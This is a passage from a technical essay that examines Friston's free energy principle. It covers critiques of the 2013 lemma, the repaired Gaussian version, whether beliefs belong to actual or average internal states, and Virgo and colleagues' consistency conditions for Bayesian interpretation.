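The divergence is now zero everywhere, so free energy equals surprisal and the lemma's equations reduce to the ones Friston had before he introduced q. They hold for every system that met those earlier equations, so the lemma adds a name but no new fact about the motion. The belief also no longer depends on the interior. In the toy model, a tension of 2 gives a bell curve centred on −1 whether the interior is at −1, 0 or 5, because the membrane alone determines the posterior.

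The lemma therefore has a problem whichever way q is defined. If q depends on internal states alone, it may not exist, and where it does exist in a linear system, its centre cannot track the external states. If q may depend on the blanket, the lemma is trivially true but still does not require q to equal the posterior, because the fixed bell curve from the chain remains a permissible choice.

Millidge and colleagues present the trivial version, which they call the particular free energy. They stipulate that q is the true posterior and admit that this is "somewhat a mathematical trick". They defend it as a useful way of thinking, on which a system always performs correct inference because its model of the world is its own steady-state density, and any q that differs from the posterior comes from the modeller. This rightly attributes the approximation to the modeller. But it also means that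 a system would infer correctly however its interior behaved, so we could learn nothing about the interior from the claim that it does.

### What the reply answers

Friston and colleagues accept some of these observations but maintain that none undermines the principle. They mainly answer that the lemma attaches beliefs to the average internal state μ̄(b), and that Biehl and colleagues ignore this in their counterexamples. They concede that the 2013 paper "failed to specify" it. Biehl and colleagues had already said that later formulations use the most likely internal state, that their counterexamples do not apply to these, and that the result is "a different proposal". The two sides therefore largely agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether the old lemma was incompletely stated or false. The lemma as written, with q a function of the internal state itself, is false.

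The change answers the objection that q need not exist. When σ exists, one can assign each average interior the posterior for the same blanket state, and the centre of the belief then moves with the evidence. The two counterexamples also fall outside the revised lemma, because neither has a map. In the pump example, the average interior is always zero while the average pond varies with a. The chain has the same structure as the two-layered membrane, whose average interior follows one layer while the average pond follows the other. But μ̄(b) depends only on the blanket, so the revision is somewhat closer to the trivial reading, and the actual interior again plays no part in determining the belief.

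Another of Friston and colleagues' repairs is hard to combine with this one. Sparse coupling between states and conditional independence do not imply each other, so they restrict the principle to systems that have both. In the pattern they single out, active states are independent of external states, and sensory states of internal states, given the remaining states. The pump is then no longer a problem, because the posterior no longer depends on a. But the pattern is again a chain from η through s and a to μ, and in a Gaussian system of this form, the map σ exists only if external states are independent of the blanket. The restriction therefore removes an obstacle to the 2013 equations, but it also removes the map that the revised lemma relies on. They mention other patterns, some of which may have a map.

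#### The constant gap

Friston and colleagues reply to the objection that the divergence can be arbitrarily large by arguing that its size doesn't matter. If the divergence is the same for every average internal state, it only adds a constant to the surprisal. The surprisal and the free energy then have the same gradient, so descending one is the same motion as descending the other.

In the toy model, suppose that each average interior encodes a pond three units saltier than the true average. The pond's standard deviation is less than 0.9, so every belief is badly wrong, and the divergence is 9 at every tension. As the tension and the average interior change together, surprisal is b²/2 plus a constant, and free energy is surprisal plus 9, so their slopes are identical. The reply therefore preserves the equation but not the conclusion Friston drew from it in 2013, that the flow makes q equivalent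 to the posterior. A system's motion can count as a descent on free energy even when the beliefs assigned to it are badly wrong.

The match also depends on letting the membrane and the interior change together. If the tension is held at 2 and only the interior changes, surprisal is lowest at the average interior of −1, where its slope is zero, but the free energy of the mistaken beliefs has a slope of 6 there and is lowest at −2.5. Requiring the gap to stay constant under such changes too would be the original condition on q, which only beliefs with a fixed centre can satisfy.

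Friston and colleagues say that nothing guarantees a constant gap. They explain that anyone who could compute the gap could also compute surprisal itself, and would have no reason to use free energy. That is a good reason for statisticians to use variational methods, but it gives no reason to expect a constant gap in a cell, whose motion follows from its physics whether or not anyone can compute the gap.

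#### Exact and approximate inference

The reply then gives two readings of the motion of the average internal state. On the exact reading, q is the posterior by definition, so the divergence is zero and the system performs exact Bayesian inference. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open how internal states encode the posterior. To fill that gap, a theorist must choose a form for q, such as a bell curve whose centre depends on the average internal state. The true posterior generally will not have that form, so the divergence is nonzero and varies from place to place, and the motion only roughly follows the slope of the free energy.

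They call this second reading "approximating approximate Bayesian inference" because the system's motion approximates variational inference, which itself approximates Bayes' rule. They add that the principle is not that a self-organizing system actually minimizes variational free energy, only that one can always read its motion in this way. The exact reading is the trivial version of the lemma unless σ independently ties the posterior to the interior. The approximate reading is substantive, but no general result bounds the error in either approximation, so anyone applying it to a cell would have to find out how large the errors are in that cell.

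Friston and colleagues see the principle's practical value in engineering. An engineer can write down a model of how external states cause sensory ones, derive a free energy from it, and build a system that descends this free energy. They suggest that one would design a thermometer this way, although people built mercury thermometers long before anyone had the concept. Biehl and colleagues explicitly exempt such work from their critique because it assumes from the start that the system minimizes free energy. Such work can show that a system designed to infer does so, whereas the 2013 lemma was supposed to show that systems nobody designed also infer.

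### The repaired Gaussian version

Da Costa and colleagues state what survives of the lemma when the steady state is Gaussian and σ exists. Write N(c, V) for a bell curve with centre c and variance V, and Π(η) for the block of the precision matrix that belongs to the external states. The belief and the posterior are then

q_μ(η) = N(σ(μ), Π(η)⁻¹)

p(η | b) = N(η̄(b), Π(η)⁻¹)

Both curves have the same width by construction, so they are equal exactly when their centres coincide. Since σ takes μ̄(b) to η̄(b), this happens when μ = μ̄(b). Free energy has the explicit form

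F(b, μ) = ½ (σ(μ) − η̄(b))ᵀ Π(η) (σ(μ) − η̄(b)) − ln p(b, μ)

The first term is the divergence. It grows with the squared distance between the pond that the interior encodes and the average pond for this membrane. At a given tension, the second term is smallest when the interior is the most probable one, which for a Gaussian is the average. Both terms are therefore lowest at μ̄(b), and for every blanket state and every internal state

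F(b, μ) ≥ F(b, μ̄(b))

The toy model's formula, 2(μ + b/2)² + b²/2, shows the same thing. When the tension b is 2, the formula is lowest at an interior value μ of −1.

Da Costa and colleagues also say that q equals the posterior *only* when μ = μ̄(b). That claim requires σ to be one-to-one. In the cell with two salts, σ averages the two concentrations. When the tension is zero, an interior at (1, −1) encodes the same pond as the average interior at (0, 0), so its belief also matches the posterior. The minimum of free energy is still unique, because (0, 0) is the more probable of the two.

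They draw two further parallels. The average interior performs maximum a posteriori estimation, which means choosing the single most probable value, because σ(μ̄(b)) is the most probable external state given the blanket. The first term of F also resembles the weighted prediction error in predictive coding, a theory in which the brain compares its predictions with incoming signals. This resemblance is only formal, because the term compares σ(μ) with the average pond state for the current membrane state, and the cell has no separate reading of that average to use in a comparison.

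This version is correct, and it avoids the objections of Biehl and colleagues because q equals the posterior at the average. But most of it follows from the definitions. Surprisal is smallest at μ̄(b) whatever q is, and the divergence is also smallest there because the theorist built the centre of q from σ and took its width from the posterior. The inequality contains no equation of motion, so it would hold even for a system whose states were independent draws from the steady-state density. It identifies the interior state with the lowest free energy for each membrane state, but does not show that the interior moves to that state.

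### Relaxation after a surprise

Da Costa and colleagues simulate the motion using Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes, linear systems in which a steady pull towards the centre counteracts random fluctuations. Each run begins with an improbable blanket or sensory state, and the other variables start at the values that usually accompany it. This resembles a neuroscience experiment that presents the same unexpected stimulus many times and averages the responses.

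In the smallest system, which has one external, one blanket and one internal variable, the plotted path begins close to the line μ = μ̄(b), where inference is exact. Solenoidal flow then drives the system away from this line, into a region where the internal variable predicts the external one poorly. The same flow speeds up the return to the steady state, and the predictions become accurate again after about 100 time steps.

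In a larger system with two variables of each kind, free energy occasionally rises in individual runs, but its average over many runs falls steadily. A third system has two external, one sensory, one active and two internal variables, and starts from a surprising sensory state. Even its average free energy does not fall steadily. Solenoidal flow at first carries the active state away from the value that would minimize free energy, then helps the system settle sooner.

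Such rises are possible because free energy leaves out the actual state of the pond. Purely solenoidal motion keeps the joint surprisal of pond, membrane and interior constant, but it can bring the pond closer to normal while making the membrane more unusual, which raises free energy. Da Costa and colleagues note that in a system with no fluctuations at all, free energy would oscillate forever between a highest and a lowest value. They consider such systems unrepresentative of living things, which dissipate energy. But average free energy can still rise for a while in a dissipative system if its solenoidal flow is strong enough, so free energy does not always fall, even on average.

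Da Costa and colleagues themselves give a simple explanation for the overall decrease: regions of high probability have low free energy. A system that starts in a rare state will usually be in a more common one later. In the plots for the two larger systems, they use the average internal state instead of the actual one. The divergence is then zero at every moment, so the curve shows only how the blanket's surprisal changes.

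The two parts of free energy can be separated in the toy model while keeping the actual interior. Many copies of the cell start at a tension of 4, four standard deviations above normal, with the pond and interior drawn from their usual distributions for that tension. With equal fluctuations in all three variables and no solenoidal flow, average free energy falls from about 10.5 to about 3. The average divergence between belief and posterior starts at 0.5, rises to about 0.66 because the interior lags behind the membrane, and then returns to 0.5. The beliefs end up no closer to the posterior than they started, so the entire net fall in free energy comes from the membrane and interior returning to more ordinary states.

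## Whether the belief belongs to the actual internal state or only to its average

At steady state, the beliefs in the toy model diverge from the posterior by 0.5 on average, because the cell's interior keeps fluctuating around its average, μ̄(b). The repaired lemma avoids this gap by assigning the accurate belief to the average interior. But that average is calculated from the membrane's tension. At a tension of 2 it is −1, whether the interior at that moment is −1, 0 or 3. The accurate belief may therefore belong to the membrane or to the cell's long-run statistics, and not to the cell's current interior.

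### A belief calculated from the membrane

In the Gaussian theory of Da Costa and colleagues, the interior varies continuously, so the probability that it is exactly at μ̄(b) at a given moment is zero, and the relevant measure is how close it usually comes. At a tension of 2, the toy cell's interior has a standard deviation of about 0.7 around its average of −1, so it is within 0.5 of that average about half the time and above zero about 8% of the time. At a tension of 1, it is above zero about 24% of the time. Whenever the interior is above zero, σ assigns the cell a belief centred on a saltier pond than normal, although the membrane is evidence of a fresher one.

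Biehl and colleagues make a more general point with the data-processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If X is related to Z only through Y, then X cannot have more mutual information with Z than Y has. Here the chain is

μ → b → μ̄(b)

The arrows stand for statistical dependence, not physical causes. The average internal state is a function of the blanket state, so an observer can never learn more about that average from the actual internal state than from the blanket state. In the toy model, the tension determines the centre of the accurate belief, while the actual internal state accounts for only a third of the centre's variance. Biehl and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how far the internal states, rather than the blanket states, encode the belief.

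The definition of a Markov blanket implies that the actual interior cannot predict the outside better than the blanket can. In the toy model, the interior has about 0.06 nats of mutual information with the pond, and the membrane has about 0.20.

The inequality is compatible with the interior holding a belief, just as a photocopy can be read even though it contains no more than the original. But the theory's formula for the belief doesn't refer to the interior's actual state. If a cell's interior stuck at zero for an hour, its lifetime averages would barely change, and the formula would still assign the cell a new, accurate belief whenever the membrane moved.

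### How wrong the actual interior is

One can instead treat the cell's actual internal state as its estimate of the pond, using σ(μ) = μ, and ask how accurate it is. The errors below are calculated from the example matrix, not taken from a published result.

| Estimate of the pond | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Actual interior read through σ, μ | 1.0 |
| Always zero | 0.75 |
| Best estimate from the actual interior, μ/3 | 2/3 |
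| Best estimate from the membrane, −b/2 | 0.5 |

At any given tension, the pond and the interior vary independently around the same value, each with a variance of 0.5, so the difference between them has a variance of 1.0. An observer who ignored the cell and always guessed that the pond was normal would be more accurate than one who read the interior through σ.

The beliefs are also overconfident, since each has a variance of 0.5 but their mean squared error is 1. They again do worse than a belief that never changes when measured by KL divergence. A bell curve fixed at zero with a variance of 0.5 has an average divergence of 0.25 from the posterior, compared with 0.5 for the beliefs that change with the internal state.

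The interior carries some information, as the third row shows, but σ uses it badly by treating every fluctuation of the interior as a sign of a change in the pond. A defender could drop σ and give each interior the belief that an observer should form from that interior alone, a bell curve centred on μ/3 with a variance of 2/3. This belief depends on the actual state of the cell, is correctly calibrated, and diverges from the posterior given the membrane by only about 0.19 on average. But it does not equal that posterior even when the interior is exactly average, so adopting it would mean giving up the equality that the repaired lemma depends on.

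### Many parts inside one system

The comparison so far may be unfair to the theory, because a brain or even a cell has many internal parts whose fluctuations can cancel out. Biehl and colleagues allow for something like this. They object that the interior may spend little time near its most likely value, but they make an exception for cases where its distribution, given the blanket, has a single narrow peak.

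Suppose the cell contains N units, each responding to the tension as the single interior did, with fluctuations that are independent of each other and of the pond once the tension is known. The joint distribution of the pond and the tension has to be held fixed, because simply adding units to the precision matrix would widen the spread of the tension. If one reads the average of the units through σ, the mean squared error is

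0.5 + 0.5/N

With one unit, the error is 1.0, as before. With two it is 0.75, the same as always guessing zero, and with more than two it is lower, falling to 0.55 with 10 units and 0.505 with 100. The actual state of a large population can therefore be very close to μ̄(b), and the belief then belongs to the actual internal state at that moment as well as to its average. This is the best case for the theory, but the error never falls below the 0.5 that one can already get from the membrane.

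The cancellation depends on the units fluctuating independently. If every pair of units has a correlation of ρ at a given tension, the error of a very large population approaches 0.5 + 0.5ρ. With a correlation of 0.5 or more, no number of units does better than always guessing zero. Such correlations could easily arise. If all the units take time to respond to the same membrane, they will all lag in the same direction after a sudden change.

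The distinction between actual and average internal states makes no practical difference for a thermometer. Friston and colleagues treat the surrounding temperature as the external state, the temperature of the mercury in the bulb as the sensory state, the volume of the mercury as the active state and the height of the column as the internal state. They attach the belief about the surroundings to the expected height. People read the actual height, but the column contains so many atoms that its random fluctuations are far too small to see. The distinction could matter a great deal for a small system with noisy parts.

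### Inference "only in expectation"

In the conclusion of their reply to Biehl and colleagues, Friston and colleagues accept that the Bayesian interpretation "emerges only in expectation". They consider this unremarkable because neuroscientists routinely average brain activity too. An event-related potential, for example, is the brain's electrical response to a stimulus, averaged over many presentations so that unrelated activity cancels out.

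A simulation of interacting macromolecules illustrates the comparison. The analysis identified the pattern of activity inside a cluster that varied most closely with motion outside it, then averaged the internal activity around the six moments when this pattern was strongest. The resulting curve resembles an event-related potential. But averaging almost any fluctuating signal around its own peaks produces a peak, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the average has a special role.

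The comparison with brain recordings shows that an average can be useful for studying a system, but not that the average does the inferring. When a person presses a button on hearing a tone, the brain activity on that trial leads to the movement, and a researcher calculates the average over a hundred trials only afterwards. Event-related potentials are informative because the individual responses contain some of the average response, partly hidden by noise. The same would have to be true of the internal states the theory describes, and the arithmetic above shows that this depends on how noisy they are.

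The timing also differs, because an event-related potential follows the brain's response for some time after the stimulus, whereas μ̄(b) pairs the interior with the state of the blanket at the same instant. If the tension jumps from 0 to 2 and stays there, μ̄(b) jumps to −1 at once. The average interior of many copies of the toy cell, starting at zero, would reach about −0.63 after half a unit of time and approach −1 only gradually. The belief attached to μ̄(b) therefore changes before the interior has had time to respond.

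### The rate of an average and the average of a rate

Aguilera and colleagues argue that the same confusion affects the theory's account of motion, where writers on the free energy principle often treat two claims as one. The stricter claim is that the average state itself moves down the slope of free energy as the system evolves. The looser claim is that only the average flow points down the slope, meaning the mean rate of change of a variable over all occasions on which the blanket is in a given state.

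Let J be the matrix that specifies how strongly each variable drives itself and the others. For the external states, the two quantities are

dη̄(b)/dt = Σ(η,b) Σ(b)⁻¹ db/dt

⟨f_η⟩_b = J(η,η) η̄(b) + J(η,b) b

The top line is the rate of change of the average, which depends on how the blanket is moving, including its random fluctuations. The bottom line is the average rate of change, which depends only on where the blanket is.

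In the toy model with no solenoidal flow, the pond's saltiness changes at the rate −(2η + b), apart from fluctuations. At a tension of 2, ponds saltier than −1 are becoming fresher and ponds fresher than −1 are becoming saltier. These changes cancel, so the average rate of change across ponds at that tension is zero. But the tension tends to fall back towards normal at a rate of 2, so the average saltiness that goes with it rises from −1 towards zero at a rate of 1.

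The same is true beyond this example whenever no solenoidal flow links the external states to the others. The average flow of the external states is then zero for every blanket state, because the upward and downward pushes cancel under the posterior. Aguilera and colleagues find this in their approximation for weak couplings, and it holds exactly for any system whose flow has the form that Friston's lemma assumes.

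The interior of the toy cell behaves in the same way. Its average has the accurate belief and is already at the lowest free energy for the current tension, so it moves only because that lowest point moves with the membrane. An actual interior away from the average tends to move toward lower free energy, but its belief is usually inaccurate. The two parts of the claim, accurate belief and descent on free energy, therefore hold for different things.

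#### Weak couplings

To see how general the mismatch is, Aguilera and colleagues study linear systems in which each variable relaxes at a rate of 1 and the couplings between variables are small. With one external and one blanket variable, let u be the strength with which the blanket drives the outside, v the strength with which the outside drives the blanket, and ω the blanket's random fluctuations. To first order in the couplings,

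rate of change of the average ≈ −½(v + u)(b − ω)

average rate of change ≈ −½(v − u) b

The average flow leaves out the fluctuations and reverses the sign of u. If both couplings are positive and the blanket drives the outside more strongly than the outside drives the blanket, the actual and average rates have opposite signs, apart from the fluctuations. They agree only if u and the fluctuations are both zero. Such a system observes its surroundings without affecting them, so it lacks the action that the theory is supposed to explain.

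Aguilera and colleagues also simulated systems with two external, one sensory, one active and two internal variables. They ran the average flow forward in time to predict how the external average would move if the strict reading were true, then compared this prediction with the actual course of η̄(b). In one simulation, the couplings were randomly 0.1 or −0.1, with some set to zero and others made symmetric, and the noise was 0.1. The predicted curve wandered like a random walk, while the actual average kept returning to its normal range. The other simulation was meant to favour the theory, with no influence from the blanket on the external variables and noise of only 0.001, but the two curves still diverged.

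Integrating a rate over time is a severe test because small errors accumulate. In the favourable simulation, the systematic parts of the two rates agree to first order, and the drift comes from fluctuations that the average flow leaves out. Someone who claims only that the average flow gives the right tendency could therefore discount the drift. The first simulation is harder to discount because its systematic parts disagree as well.

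#### A spiral that looks repelling

The looser reading claims only the right tendency, and Aguilera and colleagues give an example in which the average flow gets even that wrong. Apart from fluctuations, their system obeys

dη/dt = −η + 1.2b

db/dt = −η − b

From any starting point, the system spirals in towards η = 0 and b = 0. Solving for its steady state gives an average external state of about 0.048b for a given b, or about 0.10 at b = 2. The average flow of η there is about 2.3, away from zero. But as b changes, the average external state falls towards zero at an average rate of about 0.10. The average flow is therefore a misleading guide to where the system is heading, because it points away from zero even though departures from zero die out.

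The example has no internal states and has a strong solenoidal flow between the external states and the blanket. Friston's 2013 equations exclude such a flow, but the later reply by Friston and colleagues allows it between external and sensory states, so the example cannot be set aside if b is sensory. The average flow of the external states is always zero if the theory excludes this kind of flow, but it can point the wrong way if the theory allows it.

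Aguilera and colleagues raise a further problem for the looser reading. The slope of σ converts the rate of change of the average interior into that of the average exterior, but it does not convert one average flow into the other. Defending the reading in terms of average flows alone therefore requires a new map between them. They derive one for linear systems under suitable conditions, but warn that other systems may have no unique map.

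Aguilera and colleagues compare the looser reading to saying that the members of a population act, on average, so as to maximize their evolutionary fitness. Even if that were true, it would be little help in predicting what one animal does next, which depends on its own history. The comparison is apt for the strongest claims made for the free energy principle, but less damaging to a claim about how systems recover from large disturbances. Aguilera and colleagues note that, in simulations of linear systems, the free energy gradient captures the return from highly surprising states. It fails to capture solenoidal flow and behaviour close to the steady state, where a system spends most of its time.

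### Blankets over whole paths

Part of the trouble comes from conditioning on the blanket at a single instant, which discards its history. Da Costa now favours blankets over whole paths, which require the history of the inside to be independent of the history of the outside once the whole history of the blanket is known. His thesis develops this in a chapter adapted from *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, a 2023 paper he wrote with Friston and others.

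Such a blanket follows almost directly from the rules about which states drive which. If the random fluctuations of different variables are independent, the probability of one small step in time is a product of four factors:

p(η′ | η, s, a) · p(s′ | η, s, a) · p(a′ | s, a, μ) · p(μ′ | s, a, μ)

The primes mark the values after the step. Each factor contains η or μ but never both, so if we fix the entire path of s and a, the probability of the other two paths splits into a part for the outside and a part for the inside. Any dependence between inside and outside must then come from the starting point.

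Aguilera and colleagues show that, for weak couplings, the same rules guarantee a blanket over momentary states only to first order. At second order, the inside and the outside remain dependent given the blanket's present state whenever one blanket variable drives both, because its present value doesn't determine its past effects on them. With couplings of 0.1, each such variable contributes only about 0.25% of the size of a diagonal entry to the corresponding entry in the precision matrix, but this contribution grows with the square of the couplings. Fixing the blanket's whole path removes this dependence exactly.

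The toy model shows the reverse case, in which the pond and the interior are independent given the present tension alone but have a correlation of about −0.05 given the tension's past record. This happens because the model's single membrane variable responds to both the pond and the interior. If the tension falls faster than expected, either a salty pond or a salty interior could explain it, so finding that one is salty makes the other less likely to be. Dividing the membrane into sensory and active parts prevents this correlation, because each part then responds to only one side.

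Conditioning on paths also gives the interior a history. Take a version of the cell in which the tension drives the interior but the interior has no effect on the tension. Write m for the average interior given the whole path of the tension. Then

dm/dt = −(2m + b)

When the tension jumps from 0 to 2, m moves gradually towards −1. The right-hand side is also the average of the interior's rates of change for that path of the tension. The average therefore changes at the average of those rates, so Aguilera and colleagues' objection no longer applies to this interior.

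The equality is less general than this case suggests. If the interior also drives the active states, their path carries information about the fluctuations inside, which adds a correction to the rate of change of m. The average external state also needs a correction, because each new sensory state is evidence about the outside. Bayesian filtering over a history of evidence makes this kind of correction.

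A path-based blanket also weakens one of the points Biehl and colleagues make. Under a blanket over momentary states, an observer who knew the present tension could learn nothing more about the pond from the interior, even if the interior retained traces of earlier tensions. Under a blanket over paths, those traces can add information, and the actual interior may even be the better predictor of the two. An observer still can't learn more from it than from the full history of the membrane.

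The gap between the actual interior and its average remains when the blanket is defined by its path instead of its state. In the one-way cell, the interior has a variance of 0.5 around m even if one knows the entire history of the tension. The data-processing argument still applies, since the average interior is now a function of the blanket's path. A path-based blanket also doesn't guarantee that a synchronization map exists.

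The central result Da Costa reports is that the most likely path of the internal and active states minimizes variational free energy. An actual path with random fluctuations will depart from this most likely path. He also considers organisms described on a large enough scale that classical mechanics governs their motion, though not necessarily the motion of their surroundings. Random fluctuations inside the organism are then negligible, so its actual path is the most likely one.

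This would close the gap only if the internal fluctuations are small compared with the changes the blanket causes. If the fluctuations of the pond, membrane and interior all shrank in proportion, every error in the table would shrink by the same factor, and reading the interior through σ would still be worse than always guessing zero. A Markov blanket, over states or over paths, does not guarantee that the internal fluctuations are relatively small. Someone who attributes the belief to a cell's actual interior therefore has to measure how much that interior varies when the membrane repeats the same history.

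## Stricter definitions of Bayesian inference in a physical system

The synchronization map σ assigns a belief to each internal state regardless of how the system reached that state. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) instead define when an observer can consistently interpret a system's changes of state as updates from prior to posterior beliefs.

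### The consistency condition

The definition starts with a machine, which is any system that has internal states μ, receives inputs s, and has a fixed probability of moving to each next state μ′. To interpret the machine, an observer chooses a set of hidden states h and a model of them, g(h′, s | h), which gives the probability that a hidden state h changes to h′ and produces the input s. The observer then assigns each internal state a distribution over hidden states, q(h | μ). The letter h replaces η because the hidden states are part of the interpretation, and nothing outside the machine has to correspond to them.

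Suppose the machine is in state μ, receives the input s and moves to μ′. The interpretation is consistent if

q(h′ | μ′) = Σ_h q(h | μ) g(h′, s | h) / g(s | μ)

The sum runs over all hidden states h, and g(s | μ) is the probability that the belief at μ gave to the input s. The right-hand side is the posterior that Bayes' rule prescribes for someone who held the belief at μ and then observed s. The left-hand side is the belief that the observer has already assigned to μ′. The two must agree for every internal state, every input and every move the machine can make. Virgo and colleagues prove that, for machines without randomness, agreement at each step gives the right posterior after any sequence of inputs.

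The machine performs what they call Bayesian inference if the hidden state never changes, and Bayesian filtering if that state can change between inputs, as when a navigator tracks a moving ship from a series of sightings.

A simple cell can meet this standard. Suppose its interior has no random fluctuations and, at each reading of the pond, moves to the midpoint between its old value and the reading. Let q be a bell curve centred on μ with a variance of 0.5. In the model, the pond drifts by a variance of 0.5 between readings, and the sensor's errors have a variance of 1. By each reading, the uncertainty about the pond has grown to 1, the same as the sensor's. Bayes' rule then gives the old estimate and the reading equal weight, as the cell does, and the variance returns to 0.5. But the same cell also meets the standard if the variances of q, the drift and the sensor's errors are all four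 times as large, so its behaviour doesn't determine how confident it is.

This test does not depend on how the real pond behaves. If someone moved the cell to a pond that never changed, the cell would give too much weight to the latest reading, but it would still reason consistently about a drifting pond. Virgo and colleagues want to allow for this, because a system may reason correctly from false assumptions. Under the free energy principle, by contrast, theorists derive both the model and the beliefs from the steady state of the actual system and its surroundings.

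### Trivial beliefs and noisy interiors

Every machine has at least one consistent interpretation, in which the model contains a single hidden state. This interpretation assigns every internal state the belief that the hidden state has probability 1, and no input can change that belief. Even a stone therefore meets the definition, which is informative only when the interpretation assigns different beliefs to different internal states.

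Such nontrivial interpretations can be hard to find. Virgo and colleagues show that, for machines with finitely many states, whether an interpretation is consistent depends on which moves are possible, not how probable they are. A given prior and input lead to only one posterior. If the machine could move from its present state to any other state on receiving that input, all those states would need the same belief. A machine in which every state can follow every other under every input therefore has only trivial interpretations.

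Even in the one-way version of the toy cell, Gaussian fluctuations can move the interior from any value to any other in any period of time, whatever the tension does. Virgo and colleagues prove their result only for discrete states, but the argument also works for probability densities. The actual interior of the noisy cell therefore cannot follow Bayes' rule exactly unless its belief never changes.

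The standard may be too strict for anything made of molecules. Virgo and colleagues expect that one could write similar conditions for approximate inference, which might tolerate some noise, but they don't provide any. An observer can also apply the exact standard to a coarser description of the system. For example, the voltages in a computer fluctuate constantly, but the bits they encode almost never change by accident.

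### A counter and a latch

The difference between having a correlated state and updating a belief is clearest when the hidden state has only two values. Suppose a pond is either salty or fresh and never changes, both are equally likely at first, and a sensor is right 80% of the time. A salty reading is four times as likely from a salty pond as from a fresh one, so each salty reading multiplies the odds of salt by four. The odds are 4 to 1 after one salty reading, a probability of 0.8, and 16 to 1 after two, a probability of 0.94.

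A counter can carry out this inference by adding one for each salty reading and subtracting one for each fresh reading. If the count is k, the belief that the pond is salty is

q(salty | k) = 1 / (1 + 4⁻ᵏ)

Each salty reading raises k by one, which multiplies the odds by four, as Bayes' rule requires. Virgo and colleagues use the same machine as an example, with a source that is 75% reliable.

A latch, by contrast, only copies the last reading. After one salty reading, its state is "salty", and an observer can reasonably assign it a probability of 0.8. A second salty reading leaves the latch in the same state, so the probability stays at 0.8 when it should rise to 0.94. With this sensor, only probabilities of 0 and 1 should stay the same after another salty reading. But they should also stay the same after a contrary reading, which switches the latch to its other state, so both states would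 need the same belief.

Now suppose that something redraws the pond's state at random before each reading, with even odds. Earlier readings are then irrelevant, and 0.8 is the correct probability that the pond was in the state shown by the last reading. The latch therefore meets the consistency condition exactly, while the beliefs previously assigned to the counter are overconfident.

The table gives the correct probability that the pond was salty at the last reading, even if the pond switches between salty and fresh with probability 0.1 before each new reading.

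| Readings, in order | Fixed pond | Pond that switches with probability 0.1 | Redrawn pond |
|---|---|---|---|
| salty | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| salty, salty | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| salty, salty, salty | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| fresh, salty | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Whether the latch updates correctly therefore depends on the model the observer attributes to it, even though its mechanism is the same in every case.

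Even for a fixed pond, the latch has a nontrivial interpretation if the observer interprets it as assuming that its sensor is infallible. Each state then represents complete certainty about what the sensor last showed. A contrary reading has a probability of zero under that belief, so the formula for updating the belief would divide by zero, and Virgo and colleagues allow any next belief in that case. The latch may therefore switch from complete certainty of salt to complete certainty of fresh water without violating the condition. They present a three-state machine that works this way and suggest that one could tighten the definition to prevent such jumps.

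One machine can also have beliefs about different things. Suppose it keeps separate totals for salty and fresh readings, both starting at one. Virgo and colleagues interpret such a machine as estimating the bias of a coin. After two salty readings, the totals are 3 and 1, and its belief about the chance of a salty reading averages 0.75. But the difference between the totals is 2, so an observer can equally interpret the machine as 94% confident that the pond is salty. The two interpretations give almost the same probability that the next reading will be salty, 0.75 for the coin and 0.76 for the pond.

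### The present reading and the whole history

Under the free energy principle, the belief is usually compared with p(η | b), the posterior given the blanket state at one instant. If the sensor's reading is treated as the blanket state, this posterior gives a probability of 0.8 to whatever the sensor shows, for both the fixed pond and the redrawn one. The latch's belief always matches this posterior, so its divergence is zero. After two salty readings, the counter's belief of 0.94 has a divergence of about 0.08 from the same posterior. When the pond is fixed, the latch therefore scores better on this measure, although the counter makes better use of the evidence. After 11 readings, the latch is right 80% of the time, while the counter gives the correct state the higher probability about 99% of the time.

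A defender could correctly object that the counter falls outside the theory. Its count carries information about the fixed pond that the present reading lacks, so the present reading isn't a Markov blanket between them. But the same reasoning excludes every system whose memory holds more information about its surroundings than its present input does, and such systems are the most obvious candidates for inference. The theory can include these systems if the blanket is defined over whole paths, but the belief should then match the posterior given the blanket's history, which is what a filter computes.

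The steady-state density alone also doesn't determine the right way to update. Over many ponds, the fixed and redrawn cases have the same joint distribution of pond and present reading, since in both cases half the ponds are salty and 80% of readings are correct. They differ only in how the pond at one reading is related to the pond at the next. Virgo and colleagues make a similar point when they compare their definition with the free energy principle. The steady-state density specifies the probability of each sensory state given the external state, but this is compatible with a model in which the external state stays fixed and with one in which it changes.

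They identify q, which is built from σ, as the free energy principle's counterpart to the beliefs in their own definition. But they don't know whether q satisfies any consistency condition. Such a condition would presumably have to describe approximate inference in continuous time.

Ignoring history sometimes loses little accuracy. In the toy cell with equal fluctuations and no solenoidal flow, knowing the whole past of the tension would reduce the variance of the best estimate for the pond only from 0.5 to about 0.47. The loss is larger when the surroundings change slowly and individual readings are unreliable, as with the fixed pond.

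### Regulators and their models

The counter and the latch only receive inputs, whereas a living cell also acts to keep its condition within bounds. The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby argued that success at this task requires a model, claiming in the title of a 1970 paper that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". By a model they meant roughly a simplified copy, whose states follow one another in the same pattern as those of the system it regulates.

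Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby's proof covers less than the title of their paper claims. The proof applies only to regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, so it leaves open whether a more complicated regulator could succeed without being a model.

Control theorists developed the related internal model principle, by which a controller that cancels a disturbance must, under suitable assumptions, contain a model of whatever causes it. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues connect this kind of model with Bayesian filtering in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025). They replace probabilities with possibilities, so a belief is the set of states that are still possible.

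Suppose a tide goes through four stages in a fixed order and brings salt into a pond at stages 1 and 3. A cell's pump alternates between on and off and has settled into step with the tide. Each stage corresponds to one state of the pump, so the pump is a simplified copy of the tide. Reversing this correspondence gives a belief about the tide for each state of the pump. When the pump is on, the belief is that the tide is at stage 1 or 3, and when it is off, that the tide is at stage 2 or 4. Baltieri and colleagues prove that beliefs obtained this way always change consistently with Bayesian filtering.

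This is a very limited kind of filtering, because the pump predicts the next stage of the tide but never uses observations to correct its prediction. The beliefs for different controller states also have no possibilities in common, whereas a reasoner who is 80% sure of salt considers the same two possibilities as one who is 94% sure.

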